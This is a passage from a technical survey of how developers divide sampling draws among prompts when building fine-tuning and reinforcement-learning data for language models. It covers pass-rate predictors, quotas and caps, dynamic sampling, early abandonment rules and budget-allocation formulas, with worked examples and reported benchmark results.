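The paper proves that the best possible predictor using all prompts' histories has a squared error no higher than the best one using a single prompt's history. This holds because the first predictor can ignore the extra information, but it doesn't guarantee that a trained network will do better. In the paper's tests, the network's predictions matched the measured order better than separate counts for each prompt did, and they became useful before training had gone through the prompts once. On most benchmarks the network had never seen, its predictions correlated significantly with measured pass rates, though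 the correlation weakened on tasks far from the training domain.

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection*, combine prediction with fresh draws. They sample responses to 256 randomly chosen reference questions, then estimate every other question's pass rate as a weighted average of the reference rates:

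$$\hat p(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{256}a_i\,\hat p_i,\qquad a_i=\frac{e^{z_x\cdot z_i/\sqrt h}}{\sum_j e^{z_x\cdot z_j/\sqrt h}}.$$

Here $z_x$ and $z_i$ are embeddings of length h, and questions with more similar embeddings get more weight. A second small network rescales the result using the mean and spread of the reference rates. Standard embeddings were poor at telling mathematics questions apart, so the method uses an extra layer trained on top of a mathematics model. The Pearson correlation between predicted and measured difficulty, which compares the values themselves and not just their order, was above 0.7.

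Because the reference draws always come from the current model, this method has no old counts to discard. However, each selection requires 2,048 draws at 8 per reference question, half of what a full training batch of 512 questions needs. The method is also likely to overestimate p for very hard questions, since its estimate is an average that can't be lower than the lowest reference rate, and 8 draws measure each rate only in steps of an eighth.

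When an agent works over several turns, a predictor can also use the turns completed so far. *TRACE* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one predictor for both prompts not yet attempted and partly finished attempts. On questions that required combining several facts, the predictor's error fell as it received more turns of the attempt.

Zou and colleagues argue that the order of the predictions matters more for allocation than their exact values. Xiong and colleagues, who suggest a prediction network as an alternative to running counts, also ask only for relative difficulty. Relative difficulty is enough for picking the hardest or most uncertain prompts, but a 1/p rule needs the pass rates themselves. Suppose a predictor gives the example prompts pass rates of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The order is correct, but the rule would split 192 draws into 23, 56 and 113 instead of 4, 17 and 171, raising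 the hardest prompt's chance of no accepted response from 18% to 32%.

### A Gaussian process over prompt embeddings

A Gaussian process estimates a function from scattered measurements by letting each one shift the estimate at nearby points. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* uses one in its method, VIP, to predict the pass rates from which it sets budgets. VIP represents each prompt by an embedding x and writes its pass rate as $p=1/(1+e^{-g(x)})$, so that g can be any real number. The similarity between two prompts is

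$$K(x,x')=e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/(2h^2)},$$

where h sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.

Let m be the current estimate of g, starting at zero (p = 0.5) for every prompt. After sampling a batch B, VIP converts each measured pass rate into $\hat g=\ln[\hat p/(1-\hat p)]$. It sets m to ĝ for the prompts in B and updates the remaining prompts U by

$$m_U\leftarrow m_U+K_{UB}K_{BB}^{-1}(\hat g_B-m_B).$$

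The bracketed term is the difference between the new results and the predictions, and the similarity matrices determine how much of that difference to apply to each unsampled prompt.

If no draw passes, ĝ would be minus infinity, so VIP first clips the measured rate to stay between ε and 1 − ε. An unlucky batch can still lower the estimates for similar, unsampled prompts, and the choice of ε can greatly change by how much. Suppose a sampled prompt fails all 8 draws and an unsampled prompt has similarity 0.8 to it, with both starting at p = 0.5. The unsampled prompt's prediction falls to 0.025 with ε = 0.01 and to 0.087 with ε = 0.05. If one of the 8 draws had passed, it would be 0.17 with either ε.

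VIP keeps up with a changing model by fully replacing a prompt's old estimate each time it samples that prompt. The update doesn't account for the number of draws behind each measurement, so 3 failures count as much as 30. Running counts account for the number of draws better, but the Gaussian process gives better estimates for prompts without recent draws.

To test its Gaussian process predictor, the VIP paper recorded pass rates over 55 training steps for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The predictor's average error was lower throughout than that of a moving average or ridge regression (a simple linear method), though the paper shows this only in a graph, without stating the figures. The predictor took 0.7 seconds per step after a one-off calculation of 11 seconds, while sampling the responses took about 2,800 seconds with the smaller model. But its table of similarities grows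 with the square of the number of prompts, so a pool of a million would need a different approach.

### The bias from stopping on a pass

All these methods start from a measured pass rate, usually the number accepted divided by the number drawn. This is unbiased when the developer fixes the number of draws in advance. If sampling stops at the first acceptance, it is too high on average:

$$E\left[\frac1N\right]=\frac{p}{1-p}\ln\frac1p,$$

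where N is the number of draws. For the three example prompts the average is 0.69, 0.26 and 0.047, instead of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01. The reason is that early passes give very high estimates (a pass on the first draw gives 1), and sampling stops before later failures can bring them down.

Statisticians call sampling until a fixed number of successes *inverse binomial sampling*. In 1945 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane gave an unbiased estimate for it. If the developer stops at the K-th pass, on draw N, and K is at least 2, the estimate is

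$$\hat p=\frac{K-1}{N-1}.$$

The last draw is always a pass, because that is what ended the sampling, so the formula leaves it out. To check it, multiply the estimate by the probability of stopping at draw N:

$$\frac{K-1}{N-1}\binom{N-1}{K-1}p^K(1-p)^{N-K}=p\cdot\binom{N-2}{K-2}p^{K-1}(1-p)^{N-K}.$$

The factor after the first p on the right is the probability that the (K − 1)-th pass comes on draw N − 1. These probabilities add up to 1 over all possible values of N, so the average estimate is p. The formula fails when K = 1. The only unbiased estimate is then 1 if the first draw passes and 0 otherwise, which is useless for a single prompt.

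At p = 0.1, the uncorrected ratio K/N averages 0.17 with a quota of 2 and about 0.106 with a quota of 16, so the correction matters mainly for small quotas. If the developer also caps the number of draws, the unbiased estimate is (K − 1)/(N − 1) for prompts that reach the quota and the uncorrected ratio of passes to draws for those that reach the cap first.

Xiong and colleagues use the plain ratio in the version of their method that stops on success, but they sample in rounds and check only at the end of each one, which reduces the bias. With rounds of 16 and a quota of one, the ratio averages 0.11 at p = 0.1, but at p = 0.01 it averages 0.022, more than twice the true rate.

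Some uses of the data need no correction. If there is no cap and the developer checks after every draw, N/K is an unbiased estimate of 1/p and can be used directly as a weight. The Beta update is the same whether the developer fixed N or K, because the probability of the observed results depends on p in the same way. For running counts, it is better to add up passes and draws separately than to average the ratios from each visit, because averaging preserves the bias however many visits there are.

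### Filters with several checks

When a filter has several checks, a low pass rate doesn't show which of them is responsible. A developer can find out by recording, for each check, how many draws reached it and how many passed. With three checks,

$$p=P(1)\,P(2\mid 1)\,P(3\mid 1,2),$$

where $P(2\mid1)$ is the chance of passing the second check after passing the first. Multiplying the measured rates gives the same estimate of p as counting the draws that pass everything, since the intermediate counts cancel. The benefit is in the diagnosis. Here are two imaginary prompts that both have a pass rate of about 0.01:

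| Check | Hard problem | Answers too long |
|---|---|---|
| Valid format | 95% | 95% |
| Correct, given valid format | 1.1% | 60% |
| Within length limit, given both | 95% | 1.75% |

In 64 draws, each prompt will probably have zero or one accepted response, but the first will average about 0.7 correct responses and the second about 36. The first needs more draws or a better model. For the second, asking for shorter answers or reconsidering the limit would take less compute. Liu and colleagues' safety prompts may have been like the second, since far more of the samples were usable at lower reasoning effort.

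A wrong reference answer produces the same pattern as a hard problem: nearly every response fails the correctness check. Agreement among the rejected responses is one clue that the reference is wrong. If 50 out of 64 give the same answer, someone should check the reference before sampling another 300.

Recording the checks separately also helps with ordering them. Suppose check A costs $c_A$ per response and passes a fraction $r_A$, and likewise for B, and that the two are independent. Running A first costs $c_A+r_Ac_B$ on average, and running B first costs $c_B+r_Bc_A$. A should come first if

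$$\frac{c_A}{1-r_A}<\frac{c_B}{1-r_B},$$

so the best order runs from the lowest cost per rejection to the highest. If a format check costs 1 unit and rejects 5% of responses, it costs 20 units per rejection. A set of program tests that costs 50 and rejects 60% comes to 83, and an AI judge that costs 200 and rejects 30% comes to 667. The cheapest check usually goes first but not always: if the format check rejected only 1%, it would cost 100 per rejection and should follow the tests.

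If the checks aren't independent, each check's pass rate depends on which checks run before it. When checking stops at the first failure, the developer also doesn't learn whether a rejected response would have passed the later checks. The developer can avoid both problems by running every check on a small random share of the draws, say 5%, and using those results to choose the order. The order should then stay fixed while the developer compares prompts, because otherwise a change in a check's recorded pass rate may reflect only its new position.

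## Sampling until enough responses pass, and when to stop

Pass rates are hardest to estimate for the prompts that need the most draws. A developer can avoid estimating them by sampling each prompt until m responses pass, where m is the *quota*, instead of fixing the number of draws. Hard prompts then get more draws automatically. Because some prompts might never reach the quota, the developer also sets a *cap*, the largest number of draws allowed for a prompt.

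### What quotas and caps cost

For each prompt, the procedure is:

1. Draw a response, run the filter, and keep the response if it passes.
2. Stop if m responses have passed or the number of draws has reached the cap. Otherwise draw again.
3. Record the number of draws, the number of passes and the reason for stopping.

Without a cap, the wait for each pass averages 1/p draws and has variance $(1-p)/p^2$. A quota of m takes m independent waits, so the total number of draws N has

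$$E[N]=\frac{m}{p},\qquad \operatorname{Var}(N)=\frac{m(1-p)}{p^2}.$$

With a quota of 4, the three example prompts need 8, 40 and 400 draws on average, with standard deviations of about 3, 19 and 199. The number of draws is therefore hardest to predict for the hardest prompt, which would need 773 draws for a 95% chance of getting four passes.

Now suppose the developer caps each prompt at 128 draws.

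| Pass rate | Draws without cap | Draws with cap | Accepted with cap | Chance of meeting quota | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 8 | 4 | practically 100% | practically 0 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 40 | 4 | 99.9% | practically 0 |
| 0.01 | 400 | 127 | 1.3 | 4% | 28% |

The cap reduces the average total from 448 draws to 175. The hardest prompt almost never meets its quota, but it still does better than when it gets 64 of 192 draws. Its chance of having no accepted response falls from 53% to 28%, and its share of the accepted responses rises from 2% to 14%.

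Training on pooled responses from an uncapped quota follows the gradient of $\ln p$, which gives more weight to prompts with low pass rates. A prompt's average weight on $\nabla p$ is its expected number of draws, so capping the draws lowers the hardest prompt's weight from 400 to 127 and leaves the easiest prompt's at 8.

Prompts tend to fall short when p is below the quota divided by the cap. With a quota of 4 and a cap of 128, that cutoff is 4/128, or about 0.03. If the developer raised the quota to 16 and kept the same cap, the cutoff would rise to 0.125, and the prompt with p = 0.1 would usually fall short too.

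Graphics processors are much faster when they generate many responses at once, so real pipelines usually sample in rounds and check the count after each round. This uses some extra draws. With rounds of 16, the three prompts would take about 16, 47 and 127 draws, or roughly 191 in total, almost the same as the budget that gave each prompt 64 draws. The developer can discard surplus passes to keep the quota exact, but should still count them when estimating p.

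### Equal quotas and quotas that favour hard questions

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) developed this method for rejection-sampling fine-tuning in *DART-Math*, after finding that MetaMathQA, a popular set of model-written solutions to math problems, was biased toward easy questions. Part of MetaMathQA consists of new solutions to the training questions in MATH, a collection of competition problems that people have graded by difficulty from Level 1 to Level 5. Level 5 has the most questions, but it supplied only 10.5% of these new solutions, and 51.1% of its questions had none. At Level 1, 98% of the questions had at least one.

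The missing questions weren't necessarily too hard. Tong and colleagues generated all their data with DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using the training questions from MATH and the easier GSM8K. With a little over 100 draws per question, this model found at least one correct answer for 90% of 500 MATH test questions.

Two datasets of about 590,000 examples each used different quotas for correct responses. One had an equal quota of 40 per question. The other had a quota proportional to the share of draws that failed, with 192 responses for the hardest questions and at least one for every question. The proportional dataset averaged 107 responses per Level 5 question, 14 per Level 1 question and 8 per GSM8K question.

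Quotas proportional to the failure rate take many more draws than equal quotas. For the three example prompts, an equal quota of 40 takes 80, 400 and 4,000 draws on average, while a quota of 192 times the failure rate takes 192, 1,728 and about 19,000.

The choice of cap therefore had a large effect on the total number of draws. With a cap of 2,048 draws, over 90% of questions met the equal quota, using about 5 million draws in total. Reaching 90% with proportional quotas required a cap of at least 8,000 and more than 15 million draws. For their experiments, Tong and colleagues met the quota for over 95% of questions, which took about 150 million draws and 160 days of computing on one A100 GPU.

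These 150 million draws produced a shared pool from which both datasets came, with a quota of 192 passing responses for every question. The larger quotas account for few of the extra draws. A question with pass rate p needs 192/p draws to meet the pool's quota and $192(1-p)/p$ to meet the proportional one. The difference is only 192 draws per question, or about 3 million across roughly 15,000 questions. So something like 130 million draws went to the hardest tenth of the questions, or almost 90,000 each, and only about half of those questions reached the quota. Tong and colleagues suggest that stopping at 85% or 90% might work about as well, but they didn't test it.

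They compared their datasets with one of the same size from the same generating model, built by drawing the same number of samples for every question. The table shows average accuracy on six math benchmarks, then accuracy on GSM8K, both in percent.

| Model trained on the data | Equal draws | Equal quota | Proportional quota | GSM8K, equal draws | GSM8K, proportional quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
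| Mistral-7B | 34.3 | 37.4 | 38.8 | 82.3 | 81.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 35.2 | 38.7 | 39.7 | 81.7 | 81.1 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3 | 49.2 | 49.4 | 88.2 | 86.8 |
| Llama3-70B | 48.5 | 49.1 | 49.3 | 90.3 | 89.6 |

The gains were clear for Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, especially on MATH, where proportional quotas added almost 7 points. The two stronger models gained only about one point on average. Tong and colleagues suspect that these models had already learned most of what they could from the questions, in which case new questions would help more than new answers to old ones. Proportional quotas slightly reduced accuracy on GSM8K for all four models, but equal quotas didn't.

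The comparison matched the number of training examples, not the number of draws. The generating model answers 53% of MATH test questions and 88% of GSM8K test questions correctly when it gives its most likely answer, so the baseline probably needed only one or two million draws. The results therefore support training on a more balanced set of a given size, but they don't show that quotas are the best use of 150 million draws. Tong and colleagues argue that the number of draws matters less because many people can reuse the dataset. That is reasonable for a public dataset, but it doesn't help a developer who needs new draws for every new model.

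Tong and colleagues also tested the effect of coverage separately from balance. Ensuring that every question in the equal-draws dataset had at least one response barely improved accuracy on MATH. Coverage helped more with easy questions, as guaranteeing one response per question in small datasets with proportional quotas raised GSM8K accuracy by about 8 points. So one example may be enough for a question the model can almost answer, while hard questions seem to need several.

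### Replacing prompts that give no signal

Reinforcement learning with GRPO needs both passes and failures in each group of responses, since a group with identical rewards produces no update. *DAPO* (2025) introduced a popular remedy, dynamic sampling. The trainer draws 16 responses for each prompt, discards every group that is all correct or all wrong, and brings in new prompts until the batch is full. In the paper's main experiment, adding dynamic sampling after the other changes raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2024 competition from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any single change.

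Dynamic sampling fills the batch by replacing prompts, whereas a quota keeps sampling responses to the same prompt. With 16 draws, the trainer discards the prompt with p = 0.01 in 85% of attempts. The model still learns from hard prompts, but less often than from those of medium difficulty.

The extra draws can take a lot of compute. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), a report on a model for Chinese school mathematics, found that dynamic sampling generated 3 to 9 times as many samples per batch. Many of these samples belonged to usable groups that the trainer threw away because the batch was already full. *DAPO* argues that the extra sampling need not slow training, because the longest responses usually determine how long generation takes. But *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) later found that dynamic sampling added over 25% to the time per step, and that accuracy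 stopped improving earlier with it than without it.

Another criticism is that dynamic sampling gives too little weight to rare correct answers. In *Learning from Hard Prompts*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated how the filter changes the average advantage, the score that determines how strongly GRPO encourages or discourages a response. In a group of G responses, the filter divides the average advantage of correct responses by $1-p^{G-1}$, the chance that the other responses include a failure, and that of wrong responses by $1-(1-p)^{G-1}$, the chance that the others include a pass. At p = 0.1 and G = 8, this multiplies the average penalty for wrong responses by 1.92 but hardly changes the average credit for correct ones.

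The formulas are right, but they make the problem look larger than it is. The average penalty rises because the filter removes all-wrong groups, whose responses had no penalty. The advantages in each remaining group are unchanged and still add up to zero.

The experiments better support putting more weight on rare successes. Gan and colleagues doubled the advantage of correct responses whenever less than half the group was correct. For models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, this raised average accuracy on seven math benchmarks by about 5 points over the best standard method.

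### Sampling until both outcomes appear

Xiong and colleagues apply the quota idea to reinforcement learning in Reinforce-Ada, so that a hard prompt gets more draws instead of being replaced. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a fixed number of responses for every active prompt.
2. Deactivate the prompts that meet an exit condition.
3. Repeat until no prompts are active or the remaining ones reach the cap.
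4. Cut each prompt's responses down to a small group of fixed size, half correct and half wrong where possible.
5. Subtract the pass rate measured over all the prompt's draws from each reward, and update the model.

Two exit conditions have been tested. The positive condition requires a set number of correct responses, like an ordinary quota. The balanced condition also requires a set number of wrong ones. The difference matters most for easy prompts. At a pass rate of 0.99, getting two correct responses takes about two draws on average, but getting two wrong ones takes 200.

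Cutting the group down keeps the compute per update fixed, and the pass rate from step 5 corrects for the selection. Suppose 2 of 32 draws pass and the trainer keeps both, along with two failures. Half of the kept responses are correct, but the measured pass rate is only 0.06. The correct responses therefore get an advantage of 0.94 and the wrong ones −0.06, so the update comes almost entirely from the rare successes.

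In the main experiments, Xiong and colleagues set the cap at 32 draws and the group size at 4, and trained for 600 steps. These are the average accuracies for a math model with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO, 4 draws | 45.3 |
| GRPO, 8 draws | 46.1 |
| GRPO, 16 draws | 47.3 |
| Dynamic sampling | 45.9 |
| Reinforce-Ada, positive condition | 46.1 |
| Reinforce-Ada, balanced condition | 47.6 |

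The balanced condition scored 0.3 points higher than GRPO with 16 draws per prompt, while using about 8 to 10. That difference is too small to rank the two methods, but matching GRPO with fewer draws is still useful. On three other models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, the balanced condition beat basic GRPO by 1.1 to 1.3 points.

The comparison gave each method the same number of updates, not the same amount of time. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a step took 102 seconds with GRPO at 4 draws, 228 seconds with the positive condition and 290 seconds with the balanced one, so GRPO could have run 2.8 times as many steps as the balanced condition in the same time. With 7 billion parameters, the balanced condition took 1.6 times as long as GRPO, partly because more prompts met the condition early and partly because the update, which the extra sampling doesn't slow, took up more of each step.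 Sampling waits for the slowest response in each round, so better software could reduce the overhead.

Early in training, many prompts needed extra draws to find a correct response. The number of draws fell as the model improved, but after about 300 steps it rose again in the balanced condition because wrong responses were now rare. Xiong and colleagues attribute the balanced condition's advantage over the positive one to these late wrong responses.

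The balanced condition's lead over GRPO was larger when training used only hard problems, which the base model had solved once or twice in 16 draws. The lead grew from 2.3 to 3.6 points for the smaller math model and from 1.3 to 2.6 for the larger one.

A version that needs fewer samples stops at the first correct response and reuses old ones. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses a quota of one and a cap of 8, and samples in stages. If all the draws for a prompt are wrong, the method replaces one of them with a correct response from an earlier training step, if it has one. In the version that worked best on average, the old response is used only to compute the advantages of the new ones, so the model learns to avoid the new mistakes but doesn't train on the old answer.

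On a general 7-billion-parameter model, this averaged 5.7 draws per prompt in the training batch, whereas dynamic sampling used the equivalent of 24. Its accuracy was 43.1%, about the same as the 42.9% for dynamic sampling, and GRPO reached 42.2%. Generation took about 200 seconds per step, compared with 250 for GRPO and 500 for dynamic sampling, further evidence that dynamic sampling's extra draws take time. The saved responses can't help with a prompt that the model has never solved, but they reduced the share of prompts with no correct response from about 30% to below 20%.

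### Giving up on a prompt early

Dynamic sampling finishes a full group before discarding it, even when the first few draws already suggest how it will end. Nomand, Voss and colleagues (2026), in *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets*, try to save these draws with a method called SARA. It first samples two responses per prompt, then continues one at a time and makes one of three decisions:

- If the prompt has produced both a correct and a wrong response, keep it and complete the group.
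- If a mixed group has become too unlikely, abandon the prompt and start a new one.
- Otherwise, draw again.

The probability of a mixed group comes from a Beta prior on the pass rate. With a uniform prior and a planned group of k responses, the chance that the group will end up mixed after n identical outcomes is

$$\frac{k-n}{k+1}.$$

For a group of 8, this is 0.67 after two identical outcomes, 0.56 after three and 0.44 after four. SARA's default threshold is 0.45, so it abandons a prompt after four passes or four failures in a row.

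This rule is strict on hard prompts. SARA would abandon the three example prompts 12.5%, 66% and 96% of the time, respectively. In 34% of the cases where it abandons the prompt with p = 0.1, four more draws would have produced a pass.

Nomand and colleagues offer four guarantees. The expected number of mixed groups lost is at most the threshold times the number of prompts abandoned. SARA needs fewer draws than dynamic sampling to fill a batch. It finds at least as many mixed groups as equal sampling does with the same fixed budget. Finding more mixed groups raises a lower bound on the expected squared size of the gradient, provided that the gradients from different groups don't tend to cancel out.

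The loss guarantee is weak at the default threshold, because it allows almost half of the abandoned groups to be useful. It also assumes that the prior describes the prompts correctly. The proofs of the savings have a more serious gap, since they omit the mixed groups that SARA abandons by mistake. If every prompt had p = 0.1, 1,000 draws would yield about 71 mixed groups under equal sampling with groups of 8, but about 64 under SARA if it completed each group it kept. Abandoning early helps only when the pool contains enough prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves.

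The pools in the experiments contained many such prompts, and only about a quarter of groups were mixed under equal sampling. The table shows average accuracy on math benchmarks for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the total number of draws. The DPS method uses past results to predict which prompts the model will solve only some of the time.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Draws |
|---|---|---|
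| Equal sampling | 46.5 | 150,000 |
| DPS | 53.1 | 150,000 |
| Dynamic sampling | 54.0 | 630,000 |
| SARA | 53.3 | 490,000 |
| SARA with DPS | 54.9 | 210,000 |

SARA used 22% fewer draws than dynamic sampling but was slightly less accurate. It is hard to recommend on its own, since DPS did about as well with less than a third of the draws. The combination is more promising because it used 67% fewer draws than dynamic sampling and was the most accurate. The pattern was the same with a 3-billion-parameter model, the largest tested.

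Nomand and colleagues report that 8.6% of the abandoned groups would have been mixed. Dividing the draws by the 19,200 groups used in training gives about 26 draws per group for SARA and 33 for dynamic sampling. At four draws per abandoned prompt, SARA must have tried about 5.4 prompts for each group it kept, while dynamic sampling tried 4.1. If the prompts were equally hard in both runs, SARA lost roughly a quarter of the usable groups, because it abandoned so many groups overall.

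Rejection-sampling fine-tuning needs a different version of the rule, because four passes in a row are a success there. Only runs of failures are a reason to stop. With a Beta(a, b) prior, the estimated pass rate after n failures is $a/(a+b+n)$, so the price of the next accepted response is about

$$\frac{a+b+n}{a}$$

draws. A developer can stop when this exceeds what another accepted response is worth. If that is 200 draws, the uniform prior allows 198 failures, but the Beta(0.1, 1.9) prior, which expects far more prompts with pass rates near zero, allows only 18. The rule stops somewhat too early when the quota is above one, because it ignores the fact that a single pass would make further passes look much cheaper. Still, the tenfold difference shows how much the decision depends on the prior, which is another reason to fit it to the whole pool.

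### When to persist with hard prompts

The main argument for abandoning hard prompts is that the same draws could yield more passing responses on easier ones. Filling a quota of 4 for one prompt at p = 0.01 takes as many draws, on average, as filling it for ten prompts at p = 0.1. Some hard prompts also have wrong reference answers, so no correct response can pass. Sampling for longer also gives wrong responses more chances to pass the filter. If a developer has far more usable prompts than draws, abandoning the hard ones is often sensible.

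This argument is weaker if models learn something from the hard prompts that they don't learn from easier ones. Tong and colleagues' results suggest that they do, at least for models without much mathematical training. Replacing hard prompts with easier ones then means the dataset takes fewer samples to build but is less useful, and the count of accepted responses won't reflect that loss.

A short run of failures is also weak evidence that a prompt is hopeless. Xiong and colleagues took 5,000 prompts from their harder training set, each of which the base model had solved once or twice in 16 draws. In another 16 draws, the base model failed every time on 984 of them, about as many as chance would produce at a pass rate of 0.1. After training with the balanced condition, the model solved these 984 prompts 36.7% of the time.

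But persistence accounts for only a little of that improvement. Ordinary GRPO reached 34.1% on the same prompts, and dynamic sampling reached 34.9%. In reinforcement learning, skipping a hard prompt for now may do little harm, because the model can improve on other prompts and return to it with a better chance of solving it.

The case for continuing to sample unsolved prompts is stronger with only one round of fine-tuning, because the developer can't return to them later with an improved model. A developer who plans several rounds can compromise by setting a moderate cap in the first round and retrying the unsolved prompts with the improved model.

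How long to keep sampling depends on how many draws each additional pass takes. Raising the cap from 64 to 128 draws increases the hardest example prompt's chance of at least one pass from 47% to 72%. But when Tong and colleagues raised the cap from 8,000 to much higher values, they gained few additional questions for a very large number of draws.

### Signs of a badly set cap

The records from each prompt usually show whether the cap is in the wrong place. It is probably too low if:

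- Many prompts reach the cap with some passes but fewer than the quota. The model can solve these prompts, and more draws would usually fill the gap. At a cap of 128, the hardest example prompt has at least one pass in 71% of the cases where it misses its quota of 4.
- Many prompts get their first pass shortly before the cap, which suggests that others would get theirs shortly after it.
- Accepted responses are still concentrated on easy prompts, because most hard prompts stop at the cap instead of the quota.

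It is probably too high if:

- Most of the draws go to prompts that end with no accepted responses.
- Doubling the cap greatly increases the total number of draws but barely changes how many prompts meet their quota.
- Responses accepted late in a long search turn out to be wrong more often than those accepted early.
- A few prompts keep the whole pipeline waiting while most of the hardware is idle.

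A single cap can be too low for some prompts and too high for others. A developer can instead extend the cap only for prompts that already have a pass. At p = 0.01, a prompt with two passes after 128 draws needs another 200 on average to reach a quota of 4. Its passes show that more draws can succeed, which the developer wouldn't know after 128 failures. But this favours prompts that were lucky early on, so prompts with the same pass rate can end up with very different numbers of responses.

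## Dividing a fixed budget by formula

With quotas, the developer doesn't know the total number of draws until sampling ends. A developer with a fixed number of draws can instead divide them in advance, using a formula based on the estimated pass rates. The formulas give very different answers. For the three example prompts and 192 draws, one formula gives the hardest prompt 171 draws and another gives it 21.

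### The square-root rule

The formulas that aim to reduce noise share one small calculation. Suppose prompt i adds an error of $a_i/n_i$ to the training update if it gets $n_i$ draws. The variance of an average shrinks in this way, with $a_i$ as the variance of a single draw. The developer wants to

$$\text{minimise }\sum_i\frac{a_i}{n_i}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i n_i=N.$$

One more draw for prompt i reduces the total error by about $a_i/n_i^2$. At the best allocation, this reduction is the same for every prompt. Otherwise the developer could lower the total by moving a draw from a prompt where it helps less to one where it helps more. Setting $a_i/n_i^2$ equal to a constant gives

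$$n_i=N\,\frac{\sqrt{a_i}}{\sum_j\sqrt{a_j}}.$$

A prompt whose draws have four times the variance therefore gets twice as many draws. Survey statisticians use the same rule, called Neyman allocation, to divide samples among groups of people.

The smallest possible total error is $(\sum_i\sqrt{a_i})^2/N$. Equal sampling multiplies this error by $1+c^2$, where $c$ is the standard deviation of the $\sqrt{a_i}$ divided by their mean, so the rule saves a lot only when prompts differ a lot in noise. For example, if half the prompts have $\sqrt a=0.3$ and half have 0.5, equal sampling needs only 6% more draws to reach the same error.

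### Noise in the training update

Yao and colleagues apply this calculation to rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in a method called GVM-RAFT. They want to estimate the gradient of $\ln p$ for each prompt. To do so, they add up $\nabla\ln\pi(y)$ over the accepted responses and divide by $np$. Each draw passes with probability p and then contributes a gradient with mean squared length $G^2$, so the variance of the estimate is at most

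$$\frac{1}{(np)^2}\cdot n\cdot pG^2=\frac{G^2}{pn}.$$

This makes $a=G^2/p$, and the square-root rule gives draws in proportion to $G/\sqrt p$.

Yao and colleagues' penalty for nearly impossible prompts multiplies each prompt's error by $1/(1+\alpha/p^\beta)$, which changes the allocation to

$$n\propto\frac{G}{\sqrt{p+\alpha/p^{\beta-1}}}.$$

Their experiments use α = 0.001 and β = 2. The budget then peaks at p = 0.032 and falls on both sides, so a prompt with p = 0.01 gets as many draws as one with p = 0.1, and a prompt with p = 0.002 gets as many as one with p = 0.5.

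The gradual decline below the peak hardly matters in practice, because the method estimates p from a pilot of 8 or 32 draws. With 32 draws, the smallest non-zero estimate is 1/32, which is almost exactly at the peak, and the only lower estimate is zero, which gives no draws. The penalty therefore mostly serves to exclude prompts that have no passes in the pilot.

VIP, the method in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, starts from the group comparisons of reinforcement learning. In RLOO, the trainer scores a response by subtracting the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. With rewards of 1 and −1, and some assumptions about gradient size, the variance of a prompt's update is

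$$\frac{4\sigma^2p(1-p)}{n-1},$$

where σ² is the variance of the length of a response's gradient. For Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, $(n-1)/n^2$ replaces $1/(n-1)$, which makes little difference in large groups. The draws are then roughly in proportion to $\sigma\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. VIP assumes the same σ for every prompt, gives each prompt at least three draws and at most a chosen maximum, and rounds the results to whole numbers.

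### Counting prompts instead of reducing noise

A developer may care more about how many prompts have at least one accepted response. The next draw for a prompt increases coverage only if the first n draws all failed and this one passes, which has probability

$$p(1-p)^n.$$

The best allocation gives each successive draw to the prompt with the largest value of this expression. A prompt's value falls with each draw it receives, so this procedure collects the N largest gains available.

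In the running example, the first 28 draws go to the two easier prompts, because the hardest prompt's first draw raises expected coverage by only 0.01. Of the remaining 164 draws, 148 go to the hardest prompt. The last draw adds about 0.002, so a fourth prompt with p = 0.002 would get nothing. The coverage rule therefore has its own cut-off pass rate, which falls as the budget grows. Under the square-root rule, each prompt's share stays the same as the budget grows.

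The coverage rule also needs a prior, because a prompt with no passes in its pilot would otherwise have an estimated gain of zero. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Spend Rollouts*, avoid this with a method called HORA. It takes 8 draws for every prompt, combines the results with a uniform prior, and averages the gain over the resulting Beta(α, β) distribution for p. After ℓ further draws, the expected gain from one more is

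$$\frac{B(\alpha+1,\beta+\ell)}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

where B is the beta function. For a prompt that failed all 8 pilot draws, this is $9/[(9+\ell)(10+\ell)]$, which starts at 0.1 and falls slowly, so the prompt keeps receiving draws for a long time. If the three example prompts passed 4, 1 and 0 of their first 8 draws, which would be a typical result, HORA would give them 23, 58 and 111 draws in all.

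Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Knapsack RL*, adapt the idea to GRPO, which learns from a prompt only if its group contains both passes and failures. They value n draws for a prompt at

$$\left[1-p^n-(1-p)^n\right]\cdot p(1-p)^2.$$

The first factor is the chance of a mixed group. The second is an estimate of how much an update would raise the pass rate. Suppose the model has a single parameter θ, with $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The gradient of $\ln p$ is then $1-p$, so a training step moves θ by an amount proportional to $1-p$. Since p changes by $p(1-p)$ per unit of θ, the estimated gain is proportional to $p(1-p)^2$, which is largest at p = 1/3.

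Choosing the budgets with the greatest total value is a version of the knapsack problem, in which a person fills a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable items. A standard algorithm solves it in one or two seconds per training step. Li and colleagues limit each prompt to between 2 and 128 draws and take p from the model's results in the previous pass through the data. The formula assigns no value to a prompt with no successes in that pass, so these prompts share the draws left after the others have received enough.

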